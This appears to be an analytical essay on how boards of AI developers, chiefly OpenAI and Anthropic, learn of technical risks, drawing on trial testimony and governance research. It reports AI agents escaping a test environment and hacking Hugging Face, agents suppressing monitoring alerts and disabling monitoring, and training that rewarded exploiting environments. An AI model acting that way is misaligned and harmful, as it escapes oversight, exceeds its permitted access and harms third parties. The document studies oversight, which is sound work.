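Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer who probably objected to giving Wells Fargo's board the number of dismissals, reported to the head of the division where the dismissals took place. Someone in her position is more likely to speak up if the board, rather than the head of the division, decides her pay and whether she keeps her job.

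## What directors of AI companies are told

AI developers publish little about what their boards are told. The fullest record concerns OpenAI, because Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, sued the company in 2024, and its former directors and executives testified at the trial in spring 2026. Musk owns a competitor, and both sides had reasons to present the history in their favor, but the witnesses spoke under oath and agreed on much of it. For other companies, the evidence is mostly written rules about what directors should be told, which don't show what they were actually told.

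### OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that made its products. Three of the six directors were executives: Sam Altman (the CEO), Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of it on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being told about things. Toner concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that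 the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication to directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not neutral, but her account matches Toner's.

Management may not have thought the launch of ChatGPT was a matter for the board. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, OpenAI called it a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. If Altman left the launch off the agenda for that reason, he made the same kind of mistake as the Wells Fargo executives who knew about the dismissals and thought they were few. A rule that every public release must go to the board would have made his judgement unnecessary.

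That explanation doesn't fit two other episodes from the same winter, which Keach Hagey described in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Altman told directors that a safety board shared by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contested features of GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting. The independent directors heard about it when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway afterward. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman.

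Toner caught the first problem because she knew which document to ask for. No director could have asked about the India test in the same way, and the board learned of it by luck.

A separate dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about this.

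The claim also came up at the trial in a hypothetical question. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer had no knowledge of whether these assumptions were true, so his answer isn't evidence for the claim itself.

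If Altman did mislead Murati, he made the false statement to another executive, so the board could learn of it only from her or from someone she told. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of the material came from Murati. McCauley testified that by then the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

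OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but employees protested and he was back within five days. Murati herself had wanted him to stay, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. The independent directors had found sources besides the CEO, including one on the board, but they seem to have lacked a case they could make in public without exposing those sources.

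### Altman's answer and the outside review

When Altman testified in court in May 2026, he was asked whether he was completely trustworthy and said, "I believe so." He was also asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive, and he replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor.

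The company had already commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, and published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. They found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the directors, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or the company's finances.

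This summary and the former directors' testimony conflict less than they appear to. The directors complained mainly that Altman wasn't candid, which would lead to a breakdown in trust. But directors who can't trust the CEO's account of safety reviews have a safety problem too, even if no product has harmed anyone. The summary gives no findings on particular episodes, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers concluded about the India test or the claim about GPT-4 Turbo.

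Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and to remove Altman and Brockman. The new structure was still in place in autumn 2026, and Altman was still CEO that November.

### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In September 2024 it removed him and put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. The committee was therefore guaranteed information, but most of it would come from management.

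Its powers became part of an agreement with the authorities in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers from two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, sets out the ones that concern safety:

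- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and reviews how the corporation develops and deploys models.
- It can require the corporation to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but may observe meetings of the corporation's board.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

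OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or said which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore don't know whether, for example, restarting an internal test after an accident needs the committee's consent.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. On many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed a model. He said management had not pushed back.

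Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that directors of an AI company use their power over technical decisions. It would be more informative with the number of models the committee reviewed and its reasons for the two delays. The lack of pushback from managers is also ambiguous, since they may accept the committee's authority or may not mind a short delay. Kolter was describing what happens shortly before a release, but the committee's remit also covers development, where problems can arise months before anyone schedules a final review.

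Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the SSC check the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. The conditions require the corporation to give the Foundation staff and resources for free, but the agreement covering this isn't public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

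The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. If it doesn't, its part-time members rely on the company's employees for both the test results and their analysis. Borrowing staff from the corporation would save the directors time, but those staff would then return to working for the managers whose decisions they had examined.

The committee also depends on how management organises safety work lower down. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year after its restructuring, counts Preparedness as the fourth safety team that OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years. Rosie Campbell, who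 worked on an earlier safety team called AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was closing that team. Even if the Preparedness staff only moved to other departments, the SSC may have lost a single group responsible for judging how dangerous a model was.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Campbell also testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the corporation's board.

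The attorneys general had required that a second director sit only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI's appointment met that deadline with about six weeks to spare. The *OpenAI Report Card* points out that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so most of the people who oversee the corporation for the Foundation are also the corporation's own directors.

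In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is sensible advice because his own committee meets in private.

He kept his government post, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That deals with the conflict of interest, but it also means he no longer does the kind of work that keeps his expertise current. Anything he learns about OpenAI's latest models will have to come from OpenAI.

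### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an incident report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own investigation the same day. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain; Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*; and Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*.

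| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated exchange messages | A team notices during May but doesn't see the significance |
| By 26 May | Agents reach the open internet | An internal team |
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious activity to the evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" | The responders |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs | Staff who dealt with the crash |
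| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations | Staff running the evaluations |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects the suspicious activity | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
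| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the Foundation and the corporation in November 2026, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In Avcioglu's summary, OpenAI detected the activity and then told Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

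People at OpenAI noticed nearly every early sign, but they were in different teams, and each seems to have treated a sign as a fault to repair or a quirk of the test. This resembles Wells Fargo, where each department judged the dismissals by its own standard. The responders' decision on 27 June stands out because they had connected the activity to the evaluation and still let it continue, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI conceded in its report that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals. The table also reflects hindsight, since it leaves out all the odd behaviour in May and June that led to nothing.

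### What the committee knew

In July, after the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and under the SSC's oversight (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). It is less clear what the committee knew before the attack. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it didn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It asked OpenAI to explain how it had kept the committee informed in the company's first annual report on its mission.

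*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a stricter process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by the SSC. That wording doesn't show what the committee knew in June, and it could let management choose which decisions the committee sees in future.

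Staff can also be unaware of problems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved in the attack. It says it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including whenever employees' models use tools. But according to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In the earlier example, the warning that passed through four people started with a tester. Here it starts with software that the system under test may be able to disable, so a board can't fix the problem by demanding franker reports from managers.

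The California complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state was singling it out over a problem every major developer had found, and that it had published detailed reports and would keep working with the Attorney General. If the count is accurate, the number of those events that the SSC heard about before the Attorney General did would help measure the gap between what management knew and what directors were told.

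### Employees with a line to directors

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the attack. Korbak replied that the company had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for having access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

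The three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC and two other bodies. It contains a rare detail about contact between staff and directors. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he discussed it with board members and top executives. At least some directors were therefore hearing about a technical risk from someone well below the CEO.

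Outsiders can't judge who is right about the dismissals because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The dismissals may have the same effect on other employees whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, and employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably talk less, including to directors. The letter asks OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. It would be easy for the company to be equally clear about how they may approach the SSC.

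Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. This goes beyond the hotlines that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, which cover accounting. Quarterly reports can be too slow, however. Less than seven weeks passed between the day OpenAI's agents reached the internet and the start of the attack, so a concern that an employee reported in May might not have reached directors until after the attack began.

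### Anthropic's board and trustees

Anthropic assigns some oversight to people who are not directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business.

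Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has been more specific about what directors must be told. Under the version in force in 2025, the CEO and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the trustees, along with the report behind it and feedback from inside and outside the company. The officer also had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Employees could report breaches anonymously to the officer, or to a director if the report concerned the officer's own conduct. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the trust.

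Anthropic has since replaced that version, so these details may not describe what trustees receive today. The requirement to pass on feedback was the most useful part, because it let directors see whether and where reviewers disagreed instead of having to guess from management's conclusion. But the board and the trustees received all this after management had decided, and the policy didn't require their consent before launch.

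OpenAI's committee can halt a particular release, while Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, a much larger step that they are unlikely to take over a single disputed model. Trustees who disagree with a launch would have to persuade the directors they elected.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A rule requiring reports to go to directors covers only what employees have noticed and written down.

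### What other developers have written down

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Scores for board oversight were particularly low, with nine companies at 10% or less. Only three companies had a board committee for risk.

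The scores measure the content of the frameworks, and a board could be well informed without its company's framework mentioning it. A framework can also be out of date. OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, so the document leaves out the SSC's power to stop a deployment, as Not For Private Gain notes.

Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Violating it can lead to penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, mainly because it largely covers models that OpenAI offers to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. This difference is relevant to the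 Hugging Face attack, which began with an internal test.

In their 2025 frameworks, Google and Meta gave decisions about dangerous capabilities to internal councils and senior managers, and xAI assigned owners to individual risks. Who controls these companies may matter more than their written frameworks. Mark Zuckerberg is both CEO and chair of Meta and holds most of its votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. An independent Meta director who learned that a model was dangerous could vote against releasing it, but Zuckerberg could replace her. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, so the board that oversees its models also oversees rockets and satellites.

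In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). If the signatories carry it out, such committees will become much more common than Stelling and colleagues found. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The European code goes further in one respect. It calls for companies to specify which people or bodies are responsible for overseeing severe risks, and a board committee is one way to meet that requirement.

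### Evaluators inside the building

The role of the accord's outside auditor overlaps with what companies had already promised. Earlier in September, Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

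Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI presented the scheme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

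Critics think OpenAI's new safety program falls short of Altman's promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that they don't have an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

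The limits on conversation matter because of what happened in May. One team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating, and another had seen them reach the internet. Colleagues usually mention such things in messages before anyone writes a report, so an assessor who reads only the material for an agreed question might miss them.

Apollo's terms for publishing its results are fairly strong. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

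These terms protect the company's secrets from its competitors and the public. The company doesn't need that protection from the SSC, whose members already have a duty to keep such things confidential. The SSC could ask Apollo for the uncut reports and a list of everything OpenAI declined to confirm.

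## What the research predicts for boards overseeing technical AI risk

Nobody seems to have measured whether one kind of board makes an AI developer safer than another. There are only a handful of leading developers, and they publish little about what their directors hear. The six predictions below apply findings about ordinary companies and banks to AI developers. Some fit the public record well, but most of that record concerns OpenAI, and a few episodes at one company can't confirm any of them.

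Jonas Schuett has applied research on corporate risk management to AI developers. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) argued that non-executive directors need an independent ally inside the company because they work part-time and depend heavily on executives for information. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) added that executives may tell directors what they think the board wants to hear.

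### Tougher boards may hear less

Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards implies that a CEO will tell a more independent board less. The prediction is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much CEOs tell their boards. It holds only if directors can't get the information elsewhere, the CEO cares a great deal about staying in control, and she faces no penalty for withholding it.

OpenAI's independent directors in 2022 and 2023 were willing to dismiss the CEO, had few sources of their own, and learned of important events by accident. This is consistent with the prediction that managers share less with boards that are more willing to act against them, but the CEO could also have thought the board didn't need to know. We can't tell which explanation is right because there was no friendlier OpenAI board with the same formal access to compare.

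OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) more independent in 2024 by removing Altman from it, and promised the committee regular briefings at the same time. By Kolter's account, management has not resisted the committee's requests since. This is not a counterexample to the prediction, which doesn't cover cases where a committee gains access along with independence.

Schuett treats Altman's dismissal as a warning about how much damage an information gap can do, but he thinks it is hard to tell what an internal audit team would have changed. An auditor who routinely checked safety approvals would probably have caught the missing approvals for GPT-4, as Toner did. It is less clear whether an auditor would have heard about the test in India.

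### Independent directors and secret models

Duchin and colleagues found that adding independent directors helped companies that analysts could easily understand and hurt those that analysts struggled to forecast. Few analysts cover private AI developers, but outside evaluators' results could take the place of analysts' forecasts in showing how hard a developer is to understand. A researcher would measure how many groups can test a model with real access, how often they miss something found later, and how much their results differ.

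A developer usually publishes a report when it releases a model, and anyone can try to break the model, but almost nobody outside the company can check a model that only employees use. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, concluded that the risks of using advanced models internally before release remain largely outside the scope of external assurance. Regulation may leave the same gap. The internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack may not fall under Europe's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

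Outside testing also makes released models easier for directors to assess, but by less than it might seem. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes verifying developers' safety claims with deep access to non-public information.

If the difficulty of getting information limits independent directors as it does in ordinary companies, they should add more to decisions about releases than to decisions about internal testing. The limited record is consistent with this. The SSC has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, but there is no public sign that it intervened in the internal evaluations before the Hugging Face attack. A simpler explanation is that the committee's formal reviews happen just before release, so it has little occasion to act earlier.

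Management also determines much of this cost. An AI developer can let outsiders test a model before employees start using it, and its board can demand that it do so.

The harm that Duchin and colleagues found may not extend to safety oversight. If an AI model might cause serious harm, an unnecessary refusal to release it costs the company revenue, while a mistaken approval could do far greater harm to other people. Uninformed caution is therefore less of a fault in a safety committee than on an ordinary board, as long as the directors refuse when in doubt.

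### Whether directors see delay as an option

The boards in the Israeli minutes had more than one option in only about 1% of decisions. If AI developers work the same way, directors will usually receive a proposal to release a model without a worked-out alternative, such as releasing it two months later. This prediction depends on management writing the proposals and on directors finding them hard to refuse.

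A board can gain influence by settling in advance what happens if it rejects a proposal. Suppose directors think a model needs eight more weeks of testing and consider each week too many as bad as each week too few. Management proposes to release it immediately. If directors expect a refusal to cause an open-ended delay lasting about 20 weeks, they will approve, because immediate release is eight weeks from what they want and a 20-week delay is twelve weeks from it. If the rules instead require four more weeks of testing and another vote after a refusal, directors will reject any proposal with less than four weeks of testing.

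Companies have written clearer rules for approving models than for holding them back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised version) assessed twelve companies and gave ten of them at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to go ahead. Only four scored 50% for committing to stop development when safeguards fall short, and most of the rest scored 25% or less. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto. In 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

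Kolter's testimony shows that directors at OpenAI can get a delay if they ask for one, but not that management has ever offered one. The prediction is about what is in the papers that directors receive, and no AI developer has published those papers.

### Warnings that stop below the top

The AI record best fits the prediction that warnings often fail to reach the board. Warnings stopped below the board at Wells Fargo and allegedly at Blue Bell, and Campos and colleagues expect the same at AI developers. They argue that incentives to report good news at each level of management can leave senior managers with only a small fraction of the information they need. If so, a board may learn very little even when the CEO shares everything they know.

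Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the warning of 27 June went no further than OpenAI's on-call staff. Employees who knew about the agents' message board also seem not to have told the executives responsible for security.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. Engineers at OpenAI saw the traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. The news may have stopped for a different reason than at Wells Fargo, where someone removed the number of dismissals from a board paper, because at OpenAI it could stop without anyone softening it. A rule that staff must report whatever they consider serious would have failed, because the engineers didn't consider the traffic serious. Under a rule that named the event, such as an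 agent reaching the open internet from a closed test, they would have reported it anyway.

The timing of board meetings also matters. The average S&P 500 board meets 7.7 times a year, or about every 47 days. If its meetings are evenly spaced, there is about a 30% chance that one falls in the 14 days between the alert of 27 June and the start of the attack. A scheduled meeting would almost certainly have fallen in the 46 days between 26 May, when agents had already reached the internet, and the attack. An early, ambiguous sign can wait for the next meeting if someone puts it on the agenda, but directors need a phone call about a late one.

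AI companies' written rules often direct test results to management. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon's staff must report dangerous results to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and a lawyer. OpenAI's results go to its internal Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's rules, in the version they scored, were unusual in also directing reports on capabilities and safeguards to the board.

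### Expertise that is relevant and independent

Expert directors seem to help when their experience is recent, they sit on the committee that sees the details, and they have a standard to compare the company with. Boards overseeing AI risk will have trouble finding such a standard, because developers and researchers are still working out how to test models.

There is too little evidence to test this prediction. Kolter and Christiano are technical experts on OpenAI's SSC, but two people at one company are too few to separate the effect of their expertise from that of the committee's legal powers. Suitable candidates are also scarce. Schuett saw few with experience of both AI and internal audit. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) thought that most members of such a board would lack the expertise to review a company's risk management, and that part-time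 members might lack the time.

Some of the work doesn't need someone who has trained models. Gomez and colleagues divide what an auditor could check into three layers:

- the model's own behaviour and capabilities;
- the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls;
- governance, including who can approve a release and how staff raise a problem.

Auditing governance takes little technical knowledge, and the findings last longer than those from model audits, which require scarce specialists and go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. A director with an ordinary background in audit could have asked OpenAI who was allowed to let an evaluation continue after a security alert, and whether anyone more senior had to hear about it.

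Expert directors may also make AI boards more willing to take risks. Minton and colleagues linked expert directors to more risk-taking at banks, where shareholders didn't bear all the losses. An AI accident could also mostly harm people outside the company. Stelling and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have had clauses that allow them to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. An expert director is best able to argue that a release adds little danger because a competitor's model can already do the same things. That argument may be correct for each release and still allow the whole industry's standards to fall.

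Christiano's public warnings about losing control of AI suggest that he, at least, doesn't have a large appetite for risk. But OpenAI appointed him under conditions state officials had imposed, so his views are weak evidence of what kind of experts a company would choose for itself.

### Second channels that fail for the same reasons

Another source of information helps a board most when it covers things the CEO misses. The best-known way to provide one is the *three lines* model, which Schuett proposed applying to AI developers. The people who build products manage the risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board.

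Internal auditors can tell directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of the risks, which another risk report can't do. For example, they could ask why the company didn't test for a certain capability, or whether the people who wanted to release the model also interpreted its test results.

Even supporters of the model have little evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence he cites on internal audit includes a survey at 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of business units that had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The survey recorded only managers' impressions, and the companies may have made other changes besides auditing. Critics of the model say that putting several people in charge leaves nobody in charge. They also warn that risk specialists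 may not realise they see only what the product teams choose to show them, in which case the second channel fails along with the first.

Schuett answers that the details of how a company sets up the model matter more than the model itself. He also accepts that executives may find informal ways to influence auditors, and that audits can delay a release by weeks or months. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. The European Union's code of practice now asks companies that sign it to assign someone to assess their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose the assessor.

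The Hugging Face attack shows how management can narrow an outside channel without interfering with its findings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report concentrated on how the agents worked together. The signs that staff noticed in May and the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue fell outside those dates. The SSC could have set a wider period, which would have taught it more about its own blind spots.

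Limits on outside evaluation are common. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. None of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Directors also need to know which kind of review they are getting. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. If OpenAI's rules allowed on-call staff to let the evaluation run, a compliance review would have found no violation on 27 June.

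Rosenbacke and colleagues think outside checks are too weak because evaluators can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. They point out that different people hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. A board committee with its own evaluators would combine the ability to check with the authority to stop. However, Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to catch their mistakes, and a board committee could have the same effect.

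### Where the comparison may fail

Schuett doubts that every finding about risk management in other industries will apply to AI companies, which focus on research and make a technology with unusually broad risks. Four differences matter most for boards.

The studies measure profits, market value, accounting errors or bank losses, which vary every year at every company, whereas catastrophes are rare. Suppose a company with a weak board has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and a strong board cuts that to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 4,700 years of company data for each kind of board. Collecting that much data from twelve developers would take almost 800 years. No study of outcomes will therefore settle which boards prevent AI disasters, and a board that is good for profits may not be good for safety.

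Most of the theory assumes that management knows something the board doesn't, but some AI risks may be unknown to both. Suppose a model has ten dangerous behaviours, the developer's tests find six, and managers tell the board about four. With perfect reporting, the board would learn about all six, but the other four would stay hidden until someone designed a better test.

Much of the risk from AI may be hidden from managers as well as directors. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that nobody can test for all of them, and that developers have little historical data for estimating risks. OpenAI's report on the attack found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, The Next Web reports. If managers hadn't known this, they couldn't have told the directors, however candid they were. The problem could get worse with systems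 that improve themselves, which might mislead their evaluators or change too fast for any review to follow, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*.

When the CEO also knows little, shareholders in the model by Baldenius, Meng and Qiu do better with directors who tend to oppose her. For an AI developer, this is a reason to put more money into testing that the board controls and less effort into winning the CEO's confidence.

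*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) examines how AI startups have departed from the usual corporate form. OpenAI's directors must put its public mission first on safety matters, and Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so both groups have less reason than bank experts to approve risks that pay off for shareholders.

A board's mission may also make executives less open with it. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a CEO tells the board less as their aims move apart. The aims of executives who hold shares and compete for customers may differ more from those of a mission-driven board than from those of an ordinary one. Mission-driven boards therefore need their own sources of information more than the boards in the studies do.

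An outsider can often rerun a model evaluation, whereas nobody can rerun a decision to buy a competitor to see whether the CEO's forecast was honest. A CEO who knows that someone will repeat the test has less reason to slant the result, and directors can draw a stronger conclusion if she doesn't report one. This is the most hopeful difference because it addresses the problem that makes ordinary boards dependent on management.

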